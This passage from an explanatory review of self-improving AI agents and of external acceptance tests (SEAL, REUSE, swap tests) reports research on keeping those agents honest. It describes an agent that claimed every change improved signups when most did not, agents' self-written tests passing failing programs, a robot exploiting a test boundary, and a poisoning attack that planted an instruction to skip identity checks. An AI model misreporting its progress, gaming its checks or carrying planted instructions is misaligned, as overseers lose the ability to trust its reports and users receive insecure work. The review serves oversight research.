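DeVilling interprets these figures as a loss and recovery of information, but edit distance only measures how much text changed. A model that had found the right answer should also stop editing, and a burst of editing after a check may or may not correct anything. The flat accuracy is more informative, and it agrees with an influential result by Huang and colleagues, cited in Chen and colleagues' survey, that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The survey also describes a study of literary translation in which self-revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and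 improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. Such revisions could easily persuade a reader that the content had improved too.

### An agent that always reported progress

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) measured the difference between claimed and actual progress over a longer task. An agent edited a website to attract more signups, and a simulation of the site's users, which the agent couldn't access, determined how many signed up. In each run, the agent proposed six changes one after another, and one of three gates accepted or rejected each change. Each gate was used in three runs, for a total of 54 proposed changes.

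The agent claimed that every one of the 54 changes was an improvement. In 56% of cases, signups stayed level or fell.

| Who decided whether to keep a change | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest signups reached | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of signups | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

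In one run where the agent judged itself, it accepted all six of its changes. The first three removed unnecessary steps and added a clearer headline and button, which raised signups from 33 to 104. The next three added a line about other customers, an email box and a testimonial, all standard advice for such pages, and signups fell to 91.

The stronger model was a better judge, but it rejected 37.5% of the changes that helped. It could read the whole site but could not find out how the simulated users would react. On a second task, where five written requirements defined success, the same model accepted no useless changes. The agent judging itself still accepted every change, and half brought no gain.

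Park and Choi conclude that access to the outcome matters more than the quality of the judge. The second task supports this conclusion, but the first would have been hard for any judge because the simulated users followed a formula the researchers had invented. A model that has read about real users might predict them better. The study is also a small pilot with one agent model, and signups are only a proxy. The simulation rewarded removing an email verification step, a change the stronger model had sensibly rejected because it would let in unverified accounts.

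### What self-assessment is good for

A model's review of its own work can still find real mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that self-correction is still somewhat useful when the model revisits explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a required field, instead of open-ended reasoning. It's also useful in debugging, where the model can suggest a cause and run the program to test it, so a wrong guess means just one more run.

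Similarly, Park and Choi's agent was useless at judging its own proposals, but those proposals more than tripled signups when they were selected by measured results. An agent can reasonably use its own opinion, or tests it wrote itself, to choose what to try first, as long as changes are kept only if they pass an acceptance test it doesn't control.

A negative self-assessment can also help people decide what to check. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) considers an agent that correctly finds a security hole in software, then accepts a warning from a usually reliable evaluator that investigations like this one tend to be faulty. Agolli argues that the warning is a good reason to recheck the finding or delay acting on it, but need not settle whether the finding is true. A common design would instead withdraw the finding automatically.

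Like any imperfect checker, a self-assessment rejects a lot of correct work when most of the work is correct. If 950 of an agent's 1,000 conclusions are right, and its self-assessment is correct 90% of the time for both right and wrong conclusions, it will reject 45 wrong conclusions and 95 right ones. Rechecking those 140 conclusions would find most of the agent's mistakes, but deleting all 140 would discard about two right conclusions for every wrong one.

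Agolli also warns against training an agent by rewarding agreement between its conclusions and its self-assessments. The agent could earn the reward by reasoning better, but also by approving everything it concludes.

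## Placing the acceptance test outside a self-improving system

Some agents improve themselves by editing their own code in a loop. The agent proposes a change, a test measures the changed version, and the loop keeps or discards it.

In theory, a system could wait for a proof that a change helps before making it. Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system in 2007 and called it a Gödel machine. Nobody can prove this about most changes to a real AI agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used benchmark scores instead. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

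1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring high scorers with few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, then more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

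After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0%, using the same language model throughout. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick one. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Nearly a third of the gain on those 50 tasks was specific to them. Much of the rest was general improvement, since the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which played no part in its development.

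The agents could rewrite their own code, but not the benchmarks or the program that kept the archive and chose the parents. They therefore had no control over what counted as a better agent.

### When the agent writes its own tests

Most work has no ready-made benchmark, so agents often write tests as they go. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this practice with Atari games. Each agent wrote a program to play a game and a file of tests for that program, and could revise both in each of ten rounds. The researchers separately measured how well the program played under conditions the agent never saw, such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous action.

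Seven models played five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 of them played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's programs scored 1.00 on their own tests in every game, but they lost every point in Pong, scored nothing in Seaquest and averaged 7.4 in Breakout, where the human reference score is 30.5.

Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and lost it in later edits. In one Breakout run, the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, yet the program passed nearly all of the agent's own tests throughout. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the tests an agent writes repeat its misunderstandings.

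Simple rules didn't solve the problem. One allowed only stricter tests, and another required the new program to beat a trivial program. Under either rule, four of six models did worse at Breakout than with no rule. Neither rule checks whether the new program plays better than the one it replaces.

### A hidden comparison with a one-bit answer

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SEAL, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent keeps its own tests for finding mistakes, but those tests no longer decide which changes survive. Each round works as follows:

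1. The agent submits a new program and new tests. Basic checks reject anything invalid.
2. Software outside the agent's control runs both the candidate and the *incumbent*, the current accepted version, on the same hidden game instances. These instances appear neither in the agent's tests nor in the final evaluation.
3. The software accepts the candidate unless it scores clearly worse than the incumbent.
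4. The agent learns only whether the software accepted its change. After a rejection, both the program and the tests return to their last accepted versions.

If $b$ is the incumbent's average score and $c$ the candidate's, the software accepts the candidate when

$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|)$$

Here $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how much worse a candidate may score, as an absolute amount and as a share of the incumbent's score. With $\delta_{\min} = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, a candidate needs at least 12.6 to replace an incumbent that scored 14. This slack keeps bad luck from causing a rejection, but it also lets small losses accumulate, because each accepted candidate becomes the next incumbent. Five successive losses of 10% would all pass and leave 59% of the original score. Also comparing each candidate with the best earlier version would prevent this.

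A short argument shows when a gate needs evidence from outside. Suppose a gate uses only what the agent can see, such as the results of its own tests. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that it rejects a good change, meaning one that makes nothing worse, and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a bad one. TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference in probability that the visible evidence gives to any event under good and bad changes. "The gate accepts" is one such event. Its probability is $1-\alpha$ for good changes and $\beta$ for bad ones, and these can differ by at most TV. Therefore

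$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \text{TV}$$

For example, suppose the agent's tests pass after 95% of good changes and 75% of bad ones, and nothing else the agent can see separates them better. Then TV is 0.2, so the gate's two error rates add up to at least 0.8, and at least one of them is 0.4 or more. A gate that accepts every change that passes the tests rejects 5% of good changes and accepts 75% of bad ones, for a total of 0.8, the minimum. A coin toss would have a total of 1. The gate's Youden index $J$, which is 1 minus the total, can't exceed TV.

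The bound doesn't show that an agent's own evidence is always this poor. A hidden test helps only to the extent that it separates good changes from bad ones better than the visible evidence does.

### Results on Breakout

Guo and colleagues compared several gates, with three runs for each model. The figures are average Breakout scores after ten rounds, plus or minus half the distance between the best and worst runs:

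| Model | No gate | Own tests, with rollback | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
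| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Every model did better with SEAL than with no gate, but results often varied too much between runs to show how much better. Gemini clearly improved, but Doubao's results varied so much that its averages mean little.

The case for hiding the scores is weaker than the case for having the gate. Revealing the scores made no difference for DeepSeek, and the drops for Gemini, MiniMax and Kimi were small compared with the spread. Only Doubao and GPT-5.5 did much worse with the scores revealed. Ten rounds may also be too few for an agent to learn much from the scores.

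These runs didn't all allow the same number of proposals. In a smaller pilot with four models, where they did, the average score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 when the agent's own tests were the gate and the software restored the old version after a failure, and 15.4 with SEAL. The agent's own tests with rollback therefore achieved about four fifths of SEAL's gain in the pilot. In the larger comparison, however, the same gate scored lower than no gate for three of the five models that finished. It is still unclear how much of SEAL's benefit comes from the hidden test.

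The hidden test can also be wrong. In one longer run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the hidden test score from 12.7 to 14.2, while the program's score in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the program stayed at the lower level.

Across three other games, SEAL improved the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons and tied in two. Both ties were in Pong, where the agents lost every point with or without SEAL. An agent still has to find a good program before a gate can preserve it.

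### Apparent gains from noise

Even a test that the agent can't alter will give misleading results if the loop uses it often enough. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes a case in which all versions are equally good, but each measured score includes independent random noise, and the loop keeps any version that beats the current version's score.

To be kept, a version must beat every score so far. The second version scored does this with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. With a starting version and 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

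$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2$$

The final score is the highest of 100 random draws, which is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true value if the noise is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the loop would report four successful improvements and a total gain of about 5 points. A fresh test would show no gain on average.

In practice, versions usually attempt the same tasks, so they share some of the same luck, which reduces the false gain. But an agent that sees the results can tailor its changes to those tasks, which increases the false gain. Chen, Zhu and Zheng collect examples of both selection and tailoring. When the developers of one system, Athanor, re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later scores. Another system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, went from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60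 tasks that guided its search, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it hadn't used, though those benchmarks may also be harder to improve on.

Developers can measure the false gain by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that can't help. Any improvement measured in those runs comes from selection.

### REUSE: one hidden test for many decisions

Using fresh tasks for every decision would avoid the problem, but few developers have enough of them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method for using one hidden test set throughout a run. It limits the chance of even one *false promotion*, an accepted change that brings no real improvement.

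The usual corrections for repeated testing assume that nobody used the test data to choose the candidates. In a self-improvement loop, later candidates depend on earlier results from the same data. REUSE handles this by telling the agent only which candidate it accepted, if any. For any fixed history of these decisions, the next candidates are the same whatever else the test set contains, so an ordinary statistical test of them is valid. Since nobody knows in advance which history will occur, REUSE divides its allowance for error among all possible histories.

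Suppose the agent proposes $K$ candidates in each round, and $\alpha$ is now the allowed chance of any false promotion during the run. In round $t$, after $p$ promotions, each comparison gets an error allowance of

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial term counts the sets of rounds in which the promotions could have occurred. The powers of $K$ account for which candidates could have won and how many REUSE is testing now. The remaining factors keep the total over all rounds within $\alpha$.

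REUSE compares a candidate with the incumbent only on tasks where one passes and the other fails. If they are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and eight candidates per round, a candidate that wins all of them needs at least 10 such tasks in the first round. By round 100, after three promotions, there are about 80 million possible histories, and the candidate needs 52. (The exact numbers are slightly higher, because REUSE reserves part of the allowance for estimating how large the gains are.)

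In the experiment, a small language model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. The table shows results over 30 runs with a hidden test set of 2,000 examples. The researchers judged each promotion on 50,000 other examples:

| Rule for accepting changes | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
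| Best of eight, if better than the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| A separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Error allowance divided equally over all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE accepted fewer than a quarter as many changes as the first rule, and its final program was just as good. Accepting useless changes did little harm here, so the main benefit of REUSE was that people could believe each reported improvement.

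Dividing the allowance equally also produced no false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that allowing for every history was necessary. Equal division did worse than REUSE because it is as strict in the first round as in the last, while REUSE is more lenient early, when large improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 test examples, the two ended only 0.3 points apart.

The guarantee also requires that the test set did not influence the agent before the run. A public benchmark may fail this condition if the model saw its answers in training.

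### Audits that share the judge's bias

REUSE protects against chance, but not against a score that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model judge guides the loop and gives undeserved credit for long answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write $\lambda$ for how much of this bias the final audit shares, where 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it. On average, the audit then overstates the improvement by

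$$\lambda \times (\text{increase in undeserved credit})$$

If the system learns to write longer answers and gains 10 undeserved points from the judge, it still gains 5 in an audit with $\lambda = 0.5$. Using fresh tasks doesn't help, because the fault is in the grading. A judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$ either, as Zhou's experiments on self-judging showed. Measuring $\lambda$ requires a reference without the bias, such as a program that checks the answers or a set of expert labels.

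Including a self-improving system's own grader in its evaluation can change which agent comes out ahead. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its own graders along with its agents. Its proof-writing agent seemed to beat one designed by people, but the grading panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the system's agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed agent scored 4.08.

Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't remove its bias. Lu (2026) proves in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a majority vote over independent runs makes a checker more reliable without changing which work it tends to accept. If a judge usually accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, a majority vote will accept it almost every time.

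### Testing whether the improver got better

Rising scores can't establish that a self-improving system is getting better at improving itself, which is the most ambitious claim made about such systems. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, but any improver would add 10 points to A and 80 to B because B's faults are easier to fix. If the early improver worked on A and the later one on B, the later one would look 70 points better even though the two improvers are equally good.

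A *swap test* removes this difference. It gives the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one agent and the same budget, then audits the agents they produce. In a test of a system called MetaRSI, the later improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In a test of AIDE², the agents reached 0.780 and 0.782, which its developers called inconclusive.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead compared two runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, one in which the original agent made all the modifications and one in which the improved agents made them. Progress slowed much earlier in the first run. This is good evidence that letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the improver's skill, because the improvers in the two runs were soon modifying different agents.

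A system can also score better without being able to solve anything new. In Lu's experiment with a simple program-repair task, feedback from failed checks cut the average number of checks needed to find a solution from 1,094 to about 10, but the set of 2,187 solvable problems stayed the same. A benchmark that allowed only 35 checks per problem would have shown a large improvement, entirely because the search was faster.

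Chen, Zhu and Zheng also counted how often researchers report the evidence their claims need. Their census covers 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving:

| Evidence reported | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks not used for any selection | 60% |
| Comparison with another method at an equal budget | 37% |
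| At least two complete runs, each with an audit | 22% |
| A control with useless feedback or proposals | 19% |

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with equal budgets.

The 60% is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and a person independently coded a random sample. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. In that sample, 45% of the self-described recursive systems had an evaluation on unused tasks and 14% had repeated, audited runs. The census covers only preprints that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and it misses anything the authors tried but did not report.

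### A majority answer that needs a proof

The same division of labor can work in training, where a model proposes an answer and something outside it decides whether to reward that answer. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof requirement to majority voting to avoid rewarding a popular wrong answer. The system takes the most common answer in a group of rollouts and tries to translate it into a formal statement and prove it in Lean, so each group needs only one proof attempt. If Lean accepts the proof, every rollout with that answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0.

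When the attempt fails, the method penalizes the majority answer and favors the more popular of the remaining answers, because giving every rollout zero would leave GRPO with no signal. Suppose four rollouts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20. If there is no proof that 12 is right and the penalty strength is 1, each 12 earns -0.25, each 15 earns +0.33 and the 20 earns 0.

This fallback rewards 15 without any proof, which moves the policy in the right direction if 15 is correct. But a proof attempt can also fail on a correct majority answer, because the translation was faulty or the search ran out of time, and the policy then moves away from that answer. The protection against wrong answers therefore applies only when Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement matches the question. In tests on three models, first-attempt accuracy was still comparable to that from training on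 an answer key, so the fallback seems to do more good than harm.

### A working design

Together, these results suggest separating three kinds of test:

| | Who owns it | What the system learns | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tests | The system | Everything | Whenever the system wants |
| Acceptance test | People outside the loop | Accept or reject | On a schedule, after a leak, or when it can no longer detect likely gains |
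| Final audit | People who did not run the acceptance test | Nothing during the run | After it has informed any choice |

The acceptance test runs where the system can't read or edit it, with the same protections as a checker used in training. The test's owners also control rollback and keep every old version of the system. A rule like SEAL's, which accepts any change that isn't clearly worse, is suitable for preventing losses, but a rule like REUSE's is better for claiming that each accepted change is an improvement.

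Rejected versions may still be worth exploring. Two ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents, so a test that rejected every version scoring below its parent would have ended that lineage if the search could not continue from rejected versions. Developers can let the search continue from rejected versions in isolation and use the acceptance test only to decide which versions to deploy.

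Even a one-bit decision reveals something about the hidden test, and over 200 rounds the system could in principle learn 200 yes-or-no facts. REUSE compensates by requiring stronger evidence as the run continues. With 2,000 tasks, eight candidates per round, and versions that differ on 10% of tasks, the smallest reliably detectable gain under its formula is about 2.7 points in the first round and about 6 points in round 100, after three promotions. Detecting a 2.7-point gain in round 100 would take about five times as many tasks. If the owners expect only small gains from then on, they need new hidden tasks. They should run the incumbent and the original system on the new set before using it, so that scores from before and after the change can be compared.

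An acceptance test covers only its own tasks, however well it is protected. In one robotics project in the census paper, accepted changes passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a security failure that a test of coding skill could easily miss. In an attack on a system called Hyperagents, contaminated benchmark tasks led the improver to add a standing instruction to skip the check that confirms a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Owners who discover such a fault need to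 restore a version that predates it and add a test for it.

People also have to choose what the test should measure. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their survey study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, and that systems that also rewrite the standard are rare. A fixed standard makes progress measurable but can be the wrong one. In Park and Choi's website simulation, even a perfectly sealed test that counted signups would have accepted the removal of email verification, and the site's owners would still have had to decide whether they wanted that.
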